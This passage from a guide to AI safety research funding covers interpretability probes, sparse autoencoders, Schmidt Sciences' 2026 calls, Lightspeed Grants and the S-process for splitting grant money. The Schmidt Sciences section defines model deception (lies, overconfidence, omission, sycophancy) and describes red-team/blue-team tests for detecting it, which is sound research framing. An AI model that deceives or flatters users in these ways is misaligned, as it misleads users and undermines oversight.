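2. They train a probe to tell the true statements from the false ones using only the activations.
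3. They compare the probe with a good alternative. If they have plenty of labels, they can use the same labels to train the model itself as a classifier. If labels are scarce, they can simply prompt a model to judge each statement.
4. They test the probe on a different kind of falsehood. A probe trained on factual errors might miss a model that keeps defending a lie, for example.

A probe that does worse than the alternative in step 3 can still be worth having if the two together catch more than the alternative alone.

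Another problem for researchers who want to know what a model represents is that a powerful enough probe can learn to recognise a property the model never computes. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real ones, it can fit almost anything, so its success is weak evidence about what is inside the model. This matters less to someone who only wants to catch bad behaviour, because a working probe is useful to them whether or not the model computes the property.

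Open Philanthropy expected current methods to fail at many of the tasks it wanted done, and offered to fund research into why. An applicant who isn't sure a method will work can therefore say so and explain what the field would learn from a failure, which makes a better proposal than promising success without mentioning a baseline.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In early 2025, the most widely studied way to find features in a neural network was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, then approximately reconstructs the originals from those features.

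In a simple version, *x* is the list of activations, *f* is the list of feature strengths, and *x̂* is the attempt to rebuild *x*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the values of *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ controls its strength. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing a person can recognise, such as stripes or a legal document.

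Open Philanthropy called the method a significant breakthrough but listed several problems with it. The rebuilt activations contain errors that seem to matter to how the model works and don't seem to be going away. The penalty appears to push the autoencoder towards very narrow features, so it may find many small variants of a concept and miss the general one. The method also relies on most features being off at any given time, but some things a model represents may not be sparse. For example, a model probably represents each word's position in the text all the time. Finally, the method assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and there is some evidence, though weak for language models, that this isn't always true.

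Researchers may still be able to fix these problems, or find uses where they don't matter. Many were already working on changes to the formula and on related methods. Open Philanthropy accepted that this work might succeed but still preferred proposals that differed substantially from existing methods. That preference makes sense even for a funder who is optimistic about sparse autoencoders. If a hundred people are already improving a method, a grant to one more will probably add less than a grant to someone who tries something else, such as breaking down the network's weights instead of its activations.

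Pierson's project at Berkeley avoids some of the problems. In her earlier paper, she ran a sparse autoencoder on text such as restaurant reviews, looked for features that predicted how many stars the reviewer gave, and had a language model describe those features as hypotheses that people could test. The hypotheses can be right even if the features aren't the ones the original model uses. Sparse autoencoders can therefore be useful for studying text despite their flaws, though this doesn't answer the doubts about using them to understand models.

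### Schmidt Sciences' 2026 calls

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 interpretability call excluded work on the training formula for sparse autoencoders unless the researcher also tested whether it helped people monitor models or steer their behaviour by changing their activations or weights. Open Philanthropy had only made such work less likely to get funded. The two funders have different aims, so the contrast is weak evidence of a wider turn against the method, but both wanted practical results.

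The call was a pilot on one problem, deception. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, and methods that make models more truthful. Its definition of deception included outright lies, overconfidence, leaving out information the model internally represents as relevant, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. An applicant who studied any of these could fit the call.

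This definition is hard to apply because, to label an answer as deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model internally represents as true, which is what the new methods are supposed to reveal. In easy cases a researcher can solve this, for example by first checking that the model answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to mislead. This is harder in realistic cases, where nobody knows what the model would otherwise have said.

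Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. This is a stronger test than a benchmark the researcher chose, because the blue teams can't adjust their methods to the answer.

Schmidt Sciences also required methods to outperform baselines that don't use the weights. It considered probes the best current way to detect deception, whereas Open Philanthropy had written in 2025 that probes had yet to prove useful for realistic oversight. Both could be true, since the best method may still not be good enough. Schmidt Sciences accepted that no detector yet works for every kind of deception. It welcomed negative results too, such as evidence that ordinary training consistently beats interpretability-based steering.

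Projects could last one to three years, with budgets of $300,000 to $1 million including overhead. Overhead, the share an institution takes for its general running costs, could be at most 10%. Applicants could request either money for computing or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines, which come with large amounts of storage.

The Schmidt Sciences call closed on May 26, 2026. The funder promised decisions that summer but doesn't seem to have announced any awards. It also said that signs of real progress could lead to a much larger investment, so the results matter to people who didn't apply.

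Both the interpretability call and the larger Science of Trustworthy AI call invited "individual researchers", but the phrase probably means a single researcher at an institution. The same sentence also lists universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofit research organisations, and the programme's own page mentions only researchers in academia and nonprofits. Someone without an employer should ask whether they are eligible before writing a proposal.

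The Science of Trustworthy AI call closed on May 17. Schmidt Sciences (2026) offered grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects of one to three years. The call didn't name interpretability as a topic, but interpretability could help with one of its aims, which was to control what AI systems learn as well as what they say. Grantees could also get help from software engineers and credits for using companies' models.

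Schmidt Sciences' average grant in 2025 was far smaller than $5 million, and the total Manifund expects it to give in 2026 would cover only four grants of $5 million, so that figure is a poor basis for a budget. In the 2025 round, Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they already favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Another award went to Vasilis Syrgkanis, who is working with Andrew Ilyas on making a model's written reasoning match how it reached its answer, as Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* reports.

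The larger tier was a bad fit for someone working alone. Schmidt Sciences preferred collaborations between several labs, and gave priority in that tier to projects that were clearly the lead researcher's main work. Its list of common weaknesses, which is useful to any applicant, includes proposals with no central question, vague plans to "explore" a topic, and benchmarks with no argument that they measure what they are supposed to. Applicants also did badly if they didn't explain what success would change and what they would learn from failure.

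### Where an independent researcher can apply now

The GTR AI Safety Fund looks like one of the better options, since *Funding* (2026), a March directory of AI safety funders, lists interpretability among the interests of the foundation behind it. The directory also lists the AI Alignment Foundation, which supports independent researchers and engineers who build interpretability tools. It can give them grants and act as their fiscal sponsor, and in March it was accepting applications at any time. Its entry is only a sentence long, so applicants should check the terms with the foundation.

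An interpretability project on Manifund needs a regrantor or donor who likes the topic. Ryan Kidd, who has supported interpretability work before, is an obvious person to approach. Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund also accept technical research, and both let applicants choose their own topics.

Coefficient Giving may not repeat its 2025 call for a long time. MATS's mention of a future call suggests that one is still being considered, but Coefficient Giving has been moving staff away from open calls. It would be safer to apply elsewhere now than to count on a new call.

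Researchers willing to start a company can also seek venture capital. *Funding* gives the example of the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund set up by the investment firm Menlo Ventures and the AI company Anthropic. It invests in AI startups, including some that build trust and safety tools.

Unlike grantmakers, investors buy part of a company and want it to become more valuable, so its founders need a product that customers will pay for. Schmidt Sciences, a grantmaker, asks its interpretability grantees for progress reports, a final report and meetings with its staff, and it doesn't use the meetings to judge them. Even investors who care about safety need some of their companies to make money. Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment fund, depends on profits from its investments to fund AI safety nonprofits.

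Venture capital therefore suits some interpretability work better than others. A company might pay for a tool that finds faults in its models, but hardly anyone would pay for a study of a toy network, even if it later made better tools possible. Founders may also have a commercial reason to keep their best methods private. A grant is better for a researcher who mainly wants to publish, or whose question could take years to become useful.

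## How the Lightspeed Grants round was run

Lightspeed Grants ran one round, in the summer of 2023, with Jaan Tallinn as its main funder. Its organiser, Oliver Habryka, leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. He had spent more than five years making grants at the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and thought he could offer applicants and donors something better.

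### The problems Habryka wanted to solve

Habryka (2023) complained in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* that application forms were needlessly complicated and that applicants could wait months for an answer, often hearing nothing in the meantime. The wait is worst for small projects, because someone who wants to spend two weeks testing an idea may wait months for funding, and then months more for funding to continue if the idea works.

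Donors also had a problem that Habryka called "donor-chicken". Suppose two donors like the same $60,000 project. Each would pay the whole cost if the other refused, but would rather spend the money elsewhere, so both wait and the applicant hears nothing. Lightspeed tried to prevent this by showing all its funders the same applications and evaluations and using software to split the costs. Funders could change their contributions after reading the evaluations, or pull out completely.

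A donor could avoid all this by giving to a fund such as the LTFF. But Habryka thought donors to such funds learned too little about where their money went, partly because the LTFF was publishing fewer explanations of its grants.

### Thirty days to apply

Habryka announced the round on June 7 and gave people until July 6 to apply. The budget was $5 million, and applicants could request between $5,000 and $5 million. The round was open to individuals, nonprofits and projects not backed by a charity, and Hack Club Bank acted as fiscal sponsor for those who needed one. Habryka mainly wanted to fund projects that would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI or new pathogens, or improve how important decisions are made, but he expected to fund some others too.

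The application form was supposed to take one to two hours. Habryka thought nervous applicants often spent far longer than they needed to, or kept putting the form off, so he scheduled a two-hour video call every Thursday where people could fill it in and ask questions. *Final Lightspeed Grants coworking/office hours before the application deadline* invited people to the last call, on the final day to apply.

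Austin Chen's application for Manifund shows how simple the questions were. The form asked for a CV, references, a one-sentence description, a summary and the project's goals. It also asked for a rough budget, including self-employment taxes for individuals. A commenter on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* objected that working out these taxes could easily take more than two hours. Habryka agreed, but told people to apply anyway.

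Applicants could edit their answers after submitting them, which let them correct mistakes. The original setup for editing let applicants see who else had access to the system, so Lightcone had to switch to approving each person's request by hand.

Lightcone and the funders chose about five evaluators to assess the applications, partly for their reasoning and partly because they knew applicants and their references. An evaluator who knows a reference can quickly find out whether an applicant is any good, which helps when there are hundreds of applications and only a few weeks to read them. Choosing evaluators this way also favours applicants who already know someone in the field. Habryka listed seven earlier grants he particularly liked as a guide for applicants, and at least three of those grantees (FAR.AI, MATS and Daniel Filan's podcast) also received Lightspeed money. That is only weak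 evidence of favouritism, because groups that have done well before are often worth funding.

Tallinn was also the largest funder of a separate round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had different evaluators, so Habryka said it was worth applying to both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set its amounts after Lightspeed did, and took Lightspeed's amounts into account to avoid accidentally giving anyone too much.

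Applicants who couldn't wait for the end of the round could tick a box, explain why they were in a hurry, and expect an answer within 14 days of submitting. Lightspeed called these "venture grants". The grantmakers already had budgets for similar grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Lightspeed let them spend that money on its applicants. Lightspeed planned to review each grant at the end of the round and raise or lower the budget of the person who had made it.

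### What applicants asked for and what they got

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. Applicants gave a default amount and a maximum, and the defaults came to about $150 million.

| | Amount | Share of the default requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum requests | about $350M | – |
| Default requests | about $150M | 100% |
| Worth funding, in Habryka's judgement | $15M–$20M | 10–13% |
| Announced budget | $5M | 3% |
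| Recommended in the end | $9.62M | 6% |

Habryka used the same funding bar he had applied at the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He guessed that with more time he would have found another $5 million to $10 million of good projects. By his estimate, Lightspeed recommended between a third and two thirds of what it could have spent well. The share of his own preferred projects that got funded may differ, because the other evaluators had their own favourites.

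The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists 95 Lightspeed grants, or about 16% of the requests. Three are listed under the same person's name, so there were slightly fewer recipients than grants.

The median grant was $54,900 and the average was about $101,000, while the average default request was about $250,000. Either people who asked for less were more likely to be funded, or many people got only part of what they asked for. The table leaves out the amounts requested, so outsiders can't tell which. The ten largest grants made up 37% of the money. The largest was $493,000 for the organisation Orthogonal, and the two smallest were $1,000 each, well below the $5,000 minimum for a request.

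### Two tranches of money

Lightspeed recommended grants in two tranches. The first was 68 grants worth $5.67 million, close to the announced budget. The second added $3.95 million. About half of this went to 51 people and groups who already had a first-tranche grant, although eight of them got only $1,000 more. The other half, about $1.9 million, went to 27 projects that had received nothing in the first tranche.

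The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't explain why there were two tranches. Habryka later recalled that Lightspeed got more money after making its decisions and reversed some of its rejections, which is probably the reason. The interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom seems to have benefited, since his whole $52,000 came from the second tranche. Other rejected applicants might have found a job or dropped their project by the time the extra money arrived, so funders should probably tell applicants in the rejection letter if more money might still come in.

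About $9.2 million of the $9.62 million was new money from Lightspeed. Four recipients had already received fast-track grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund or a sister organisation, and these grants replaced about $450,000 of what Lightspeed recommended in the second tranche.

The table attributes all of the round's funding to Tallinn. Smaller funders may also have contributed, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls him the "largest" funder. But the round was a poor test of Habryka's solution to donor-chicken, because that problem only arises when several donors are willing to fund the same project.

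### Promised dates and actual dates

Before the deadline, a commenter on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* asked why anyone should believe the timetable when other organisations had often failed to reply on time. Habryka thought the criticism was fair. He was confident that people would hear back around the start of August, because the evaluation process depended on that date. He also expected to keep the 14-day promise, but warned that this might mean rejecting a lot of people.

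More than 200 applicants, about a third of the total, chose the fast track. On July 29, Lightspeed emailed them all to say that the period for fast-track grants had ended and that any grant they got would come from the main round. By then, anyone who had applied on the last day had waited 23 days, and anyone who had applied on the first day had waited more than seven weeks.

Habryka remembers this differently. In a discussion titled *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again*, he wrote that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast-track grant. The email makes more sense if many applicants were still waiting for an answer, though perhaps they had received a provisional no within two weeks and stayed eligible until July 29.

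Unsurprisingly, many people ticked the box. Habryka had asked them to tick it only if a faster answer would help them substantially, but ticking it had no downside, and most people without a salary could truthfully say that it would help. The people making the fast-track grants also had to consider applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with only one budget for both. A programme that offers fast answers needs either a limit on who can ask for one or enough people to read all the requests.

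The date for the main round moved as well. The July 29 email gave August 14 as the likely date for decisions, with payments by the end of the month. The form Chen filled in already had a question about whether he needed a response "faster than mid-August", so this wouldn't have surprised everyone. The announcement had promised answers in 30 to 60 days. August 14 was 39 days after the deadline but 68 days after the launch, so counting from the launch, the delay was about a week. Habryka recalled that the decisions may have slipped by another week or two after a small hiccup.

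One applicant, who had asked for money to monitor wastewater for disease in places without a central sewage system, such as parts of Nigeria, never received his decision. He got the July 29 email, and several months later he wrote in the comments that he assumed he had been rejected but wasn't sure. Habryka checked the records, found that an email sent on August 8 had bounced, apologised and sent him its contents. Funders can easily prevent this by checking for bounced emails after sending out decisions, and applicants can write to the funder as soon as the promised date has passed.

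Opinions of the round were still fairly good. One person in the later discussion thought the decisions had taken much longer than expected but were still quick overall, and that Lightspeed had communicated much better than the LTFF, which had been slow with a large number of applications the year before. This commenter cared more about whether decisions came when expected than about how long they took, because the main problem for applicants is uncertainty. That seems right for anyone living on grants. A researcher who knows the answer will come in ten weeks can arrange other work until then, but it is hard to plan when the answer is repeatedly expected soon and doesn't come.

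The same person disliked the name because calling something "Lightspeed" invites disappointment. Someone had made the same complaint at the launch and suggested "Quite Fast Grants".

### The missing grant announcement

Lightspeed doesn't seem to have published an announcement of its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund evidently expected one. In January 2026, the fund's table still listed the purpose and receiving charity for 68 of the 95 grants as to be determined "via Lightspeed Grant announcement".

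This is disappointing in a programme whose founder had criticised the LTFF for explaining fewer of its grants. Participating funders could read the evaluators' reasoning, so Lightspeed may well have given them the insight he wanted them to have. But someone preparing an application today can't learn from the round why one project got $88,900 and another got nothing.

### Why there was no second round

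Habryka gave a lack of money to run the programme as one of the main reasons. Each of the five evaluators received $20,000, which came to about 1% of the amount recommended. The round also took about eight months of staff time at Lightcone, much of it Habryka's. He took no salary but valued a year of his time at about $700,000 to the organisation. He thought Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to keep running rounds.

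According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that it would pay only for its work on LessWrong. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) describes somewhat broader support. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.59 million for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. A new project could in principle have included another grant round, but an exit grant is a clear sign that a funder wants to stop paying for something. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which Habryka said was a poor fit with distributing millions of dollars.

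Lightcone Commons now charges a 5% fee, which on $9.62 million in grants would bring in about $480,000, close to what Habryka had said he needed for a year. About $190,000 of that would go to the evaluators, so Lightcone would have to distribute more than it did in 2023 to cover its costs. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka told Chen that he was very happy with the Lightspeed round but that it had focused on giving applicants a good experience. He said his priority now was to explain the benefits to funders.

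The end of Lightspeed was hardest on people who weren't quite ready to apply in July 2023. The announcement had said there would probably be more money in future rounds, so they could reasonably have decided to wait for the next one. Someone later asked whether it would run again soon and was told "Probably not", with a link to a prediction market that put the chance of another round before the end of 2024 at 30%.

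Someone who finished a proposal in August could still apply to the LTFF, which took applications at any time and received $197,659 from Lightspeed. But the LTFF's funding bar was then near its peak. Habryka didn't open another general round until July 2026. In the meantime, people kept finding the old announcement, and one of them asked him to add the year to the closing date so that others wouldn't waste time reading it.

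## How the S-process divides money among applicants

Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) all use the S-process to divide money among applicants. Several evaluators rank the applicants, funders decide how much to trust each evaluator, and software turns these opinions into a list of grants. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed the procedure with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the S stands for "simulation", because people can try different inputs in an app and see how the grants would change.

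### Turning opinions into numbers

An evaluator gives each project a marginal value function, which describes how much good each additional dollar would do. In the software, the evaluator defines this function as a curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money becomes useless, and the shape of the line in between. The curve can't rise, so each dollar is never worth more than the one before it.

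For example, suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar to a software tool is worth 10 points, the first dollar to a workshop is worth 5, and neither project could use more than $100,000. If the value falls in a straight line, then once a project has received *m* dollars, its next dollar is worth:

tool: 10 × (1 − *m*/100,000)

workshop: 5 × (1 − *m*/100,000)

An evaluator with $50,000 would give it all to the tool, because up to that point the tool's next dollar is worth more than the workshop's first. With $80,000, the tool would get $60,000 and the workshop $20,000, at which point another dollar to either would be worth 4 points.

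Only the ratios between an evaluator's scores affect the grants. Doubling every score would produce the same grants, so evaluators can't gain influence by scaling up all their scores.

An evaluator's influence depends on how much money the funders entrust to them. In the Lightspeed round, each funder said how much each evaluator should distribute. On *Lightcone Commons*, funders rank evaluators much as evaluators rank projects. A funder might trust Alice with money until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's first, and then divide the rest between them. Funders can also rank projects themselves and ignore the evaluators.

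### Splitting the cost of a shared favourite

Once everyone has a budget and a ranking, the software has to stop evaluators from paying for the same thing twice. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* gives the algorithm in four steps:

1. Work out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have put money into the same project, refund part of it. If four evaluators each gave $1,000, each gets back $750, so the project receives $1,000 instead of $4,000.
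3. Spend each evaluator's refund on whatever that evaluator would fund next, ignoring what the others are doing.
4. Repeat until the refunds are zero or very small.

Suppose evaluators A and B have $100,000 each. Both think project X should get $60,000 before anything else. After that, A prefers project Y and B prefers project Z. If they don't coordinate, X gets $120,000, twice what either of them wanted, while Y and Z get $40,000 each.

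A and B each gave $60,000 to X, and the S-process refunds each of them $30,000. A's refund goes to Y and B's goes to Z. X ends up with $60,000, and Y and Z with $70,000 each. This creates no new overlap between A and B, so the process stops.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes this procedure as evaluators taking turns to hand out money, which gives the same result in this example. If A and B take turns giving $1,000 at a time, X reaches $60,000 once each has given $30,000, and they then spend the rest on Y and Z.

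The more evaluators agree, the further down their lists the money goes. If A and B had the same list from top to bottom, the first refund would be $50,000 each, the next $25,000, then $12,500, and so on. Each evaluator would spend:

$100,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = $200,000

Together they would fund the first $200,000 on their shared list, which is their combined budget. Lightcone Commons therefore tells evaluators to make their rankings cover considerably more money than they expect to control.

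Participants' budgets are rarely equal. Lightcone Commons splits the cost of a shared project in proportion to each participant's total budget. If A has $150,000 and B has $50,000, A pays three quarters of the cost and B pays one quarter.

| | A pays for X | B pays for X | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 each, no coordination | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
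| $100,000 each, with refunds | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| $150,000 and $50,000, split in proportion | $45,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $105,000 | $35,000 |
| $150,000 and $50,000, split equally | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |

Under the proportional rule, each evaluator spends 30% of their budget on X. An equal split would take 60% of B's budget but only 20% of A's, which would discourage small donors from joining a round with a large one.

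Evaluators may also disagree about how much a project needs. If the budgets are again $100,000 each but B thinks X needs only $40,000, A and B share the first $40,000 and A pays the other $20,000 alone. X still gets $60,000, but Y now gets $60,000 and Z gets $80,000.

### The temptation to hide a preference

The last example also shows how an evaluator could cheat. If B agrees that X needs $60,000 but says $40,000, X loses nothing and B's favourite, Z, gains $10,000. If B left X off the list entirely, A would pay for all of X and Z would get $100,000. But if A also left X off, X would get nothing, and the evaluators would again be playing the "donor-chicken" that Habryka designed Lightspeed to prevent.

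In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has taken part in the SFF four times, says he thinks people can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious. He also thinks the SFF has been unusually good at shutting out those who try. On Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators can see one another's rankings by default, which should make gaming easier to spot. If someone has praised an applicant for years and then leaves it off the list, people will notice. Falsely claiming that the applicant needs $40,000 instead of $60,000 is much harder to detect, because reasonable people often disagree about budgets. So the S-process depends on funders choosing evaluators who are mostly honest.

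### One enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about, so a project can get money without broad support. The fund also says the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

For example, suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each. Each has a different favourite project that needs $100,000, and values every dollar given to it at 10 points, while the other two value it at zero. All three value every dollar given to a fourth project, Q, at 9 points, and Q also needs $100,000. A committee that averaged the scores would fund Q first, because Q averages 9 and each favourite averages 3.3. Under the S-process, each evaluator's money goes to their own favourite and Q gets nothing.

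The argument for letting one person's support be enough is that the best projects often look strange at first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few big successes. A committee tends to drop ideas that some members find odd, and applicants learn to write proposals that nobody could object to. Under the S-process, a researcher with an unusual idea only has to convince one person who has money to distribute. For the same reason, the LTFF's managers leaned towards applications that one of them loved.

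The process also saves time, because evaluators don't have to agree on every project and can concentrate on topics they understand. Funders can also deliberately choose evaluators who disagree with one another. Habryka says Tallinn has done this for years, and that the resulting grants have ranged from research on controlling AI to longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

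One argument against letting a single evaluator fund a project is that more evaluators mean more chances for someone to make a mistake. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of badly overrating a certain poor project, and that their mistakes are independent. With six evaluators, the chance that at least one overrates it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A majority vote would almost never approve it. A mistaken grant does come out of the evaluator's own budget, leaving less for their other choices. But this doesn't help much if the project does active harm, because evaluators who think it is dangerous can give it nothing but can't cancel someone else's grant. The SFF lets them publicly disown a grant with an asterisk in the announcement, though nobody did so in the 2023 round.

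The S-process can also produce a result that every evaluator likes less than an available alternative. In the example, each evaluator's $100,000 goes to their favourite, which they value at 10 points a dollar, for a total of 1 million points. If they had all agreed to fund Q first, each would have paid $33,333 towards it and had $66,667 left for their favourite. Each would then count 900,000 points from Q and about 667,000 from their favourite, a total of about 1.57 million.

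Lightcone Commons asks each evaluator to rank projects as if they were the only funder in the round, and anyone who follows this literally will put Q second. Evaluators can avoid this problem by talking to each other. At the SFF, they hold several meetings, vote on what to discuss and can change their inputs until the end of the last meeting. Those meetings would be a good time to look for projects like Q that fall just below the cut on everyone's list.

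### Fast-track grants and how the next round repays them

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes about six to eight months, which is too slow for someone whose money runs out in three. The fund therefore gives budgets to "speculators", who can each approve a grant before the round ends. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reported about 40 speculators in February 2025, with a combined budget of about $20 million, or about $500,000 each on average.

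The fund deducts a fast-track grant from whatever the round later recommends. If an organisation has already received *Y* dollars and the round recommends *Z*, the further payment is:

max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

An applicant can therefore only gain money from a fast-track grant. In the 2023 round, Lightcone Infrastructure had already received $250,000 when the evaluators recommended $410,000, so it was due another $160,000. The Topos Institute had received $70,000, but the evaluators recommended only $4,000, so it kept the $70,000 and got nothing more. An applicant may still lose some reputation if the evaluators rate the early grant badly.

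The speculator's budget then grows or shrinks depending on what the round's evaluators think of the grant. The SFF explains this with a speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an organisation, leaving $150,000. The next round's evaluators judge how much good that $50,000 did compared with the best dollar in the round. Say they value it at $33,000 of "first dollars", meaning that the average dollar was worth 66% as much as the best one. Tallinn also decides how much to spend in total on refilling the speculators' budgets. Alice gets:

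value of her grant × (total refill ÷ value of all speculators' grants)

If Tallinn sets the total refill at three times the value of all the grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget rises to $249,000. At that rate she breaks even if the evaluators value her grant at about $16,700, or 33 cents on the dollar. With a less generous refill, they would have to value it more highly for her to break even. Alice doesn't receive any of this money herself, and her budget only affects how many grants she can recommend.

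A speculator who wants a larger budget has to predict what the next round's evaluators will like, usually before knowing who they will be. This rewards good judgement but also conventional judgement, because a speculator loses money by backing a project that no evaluator appreciates. A speculator can still ignore this incentive and back any project they like until their budget runs out.

*Lightcone Commons* has a simpler system. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round allocates to it goes back to the grantor's budget. If the round allocates $40,000, the project gets the remaining $30,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less for future grants. Habryka encourages funders to repay part of the cost of near misses, however, and to give more to grantors with good records.

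### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guaranteed to consider only applicants who had received a fast-track grant. Evaluators could add others, but they rarely do. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications they assessed had a fast-track grant. An applicant therefore usually had to convince one speculator first and then at least one evaluator. Habryka wrote that he wouldn't feel comfortable calling the first step optional "in any meaningful way".

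Applications for the main round closed on April 22, and speculators had until May 6 to approve grants that counted towards it. Anyone who got a fast-track grant after that went into the next round instead. Someone who applied on the last day had only two weeks to get a speculator's approval, so applying early was much safer.

The SFF recommends money for independent researchers only if they have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they submit the form. They can then apply like any other charitable project. The fund also supports companies in the US, UK, Canada and Australia that are already incorporated and have a bank account.

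Twelve evaluators worked on the main round, the same number as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Six of them together had $10 million to $20 million to distribute on any topic. Another three looked for ways AI could strengthen freedom and prevent concentrations of authority, and the other three for ways it could help people with little power. These two groups had $2 million to $4 million each. The planned maximum was thus $28 million, less than half the eventual $63.13 million. The fund also ran separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own evaluators and about $2 million to $4 million.

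The evaluators had far too little time. Mowshowitz reports that over 200 applications remained after the speculators had filtered them. The fund expected evaluators to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application with no time for meetings. He has sometimes spent several times the expected hours, and still felt rushed in 2026 despite knowing many of the applicants. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load, though he still viewed the SFF positively overall.

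Unsuccessful applicants get no feedback, so they can't tell whether the evaluators disliked their project or barely read it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund encourages them to reapply because each year's round includes new evaluators. This is reasonable advice, since one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka kept the core of the S-process for Lightcone Commons but dropped many of the SFF's rules.

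| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a round | Usually requires a fast-track grant | Open to anyone who applies by the deadline |
| Individuals | Need a fiscal sponsor before applying | Can apply without one |
| What evaluators must read | At least a skim of every application with a fast-track grant | Whatever they choose |
| Meetings | Required | Optional |
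| Evaluators' involvement | One round at a time | Ongoing if they wish |
| Special topics | Two tracks and three theme rounds | None |
| Promises to match other donations | A separate programme | Treated like any other evidence |

Most of these changes save evaluators time. Mowshowitz plans to ignore applications outside his main interests, which the SFF wouldn't allow. But an application on a topic that no evaluator follows may get no serious attention, whereas at the SFF at least one evaluator has normally investigated each application.

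Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others gave $10 million too. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors together offered at least $5 million. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the LTFF offered about $2 million each, and two smaller donors offered about $300,000 in total. These tentative pledges totalled more than $24 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition even if Moskovitz had given only $1 million.

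Seven evaluators had agreed to take part when the platform launched: Habryka, Mowshowitz, Caleb Parikh, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year could join as a funder and bring their own evaluator. Habryka estimates that taking part requires two to three hours from funders who already trust an evaluator, about ten from those who don't, and about 50 from those who want to choose projects themselves.

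On $20 million in grants, funders would pay a 2% evaluator fee of $400,000 and a 3% Lightcone fee of $600,000, bringing the total to $21 million. The actual cost would be somewhat lower, because Lightcone gives large funders a discount and funders pay no evaluator fee on money they direct themselves. If seven evaluators split the $400,000 equally, each would receive about $57,000, nearly three times what the Lightspeed evaluators received in 2023.

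A new evaluator, who works for a percentage fee, should expect to spend at least 60 to 80 hours on the first round. Decent pay should attract better people and let them read more carefully. But a percentage fee rewards evaluators for attracting money, whether or not their grants turn out well. An evaluator who advises funders to wait for better projects earns nothing from that advice. Funders can partly correct this by moving their money to another evaluator in the next round.

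Nobody on the platform can veto a grant. After basic fraud checks, evaluators may recommend anyone, including people who haven't applied. Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can still send the money directly.

Funders can withdraw until the round ends. If one of them changes anything, the others can respond, because a withdrawal also affects projects that funder didn't support. In the example with equal budgets, if B's funder pulled out, A would have to pay for all of X, and Y would drop from $70,000 to $40,000 even though B never supported Y. The round ends only when every funder has approved the final list. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

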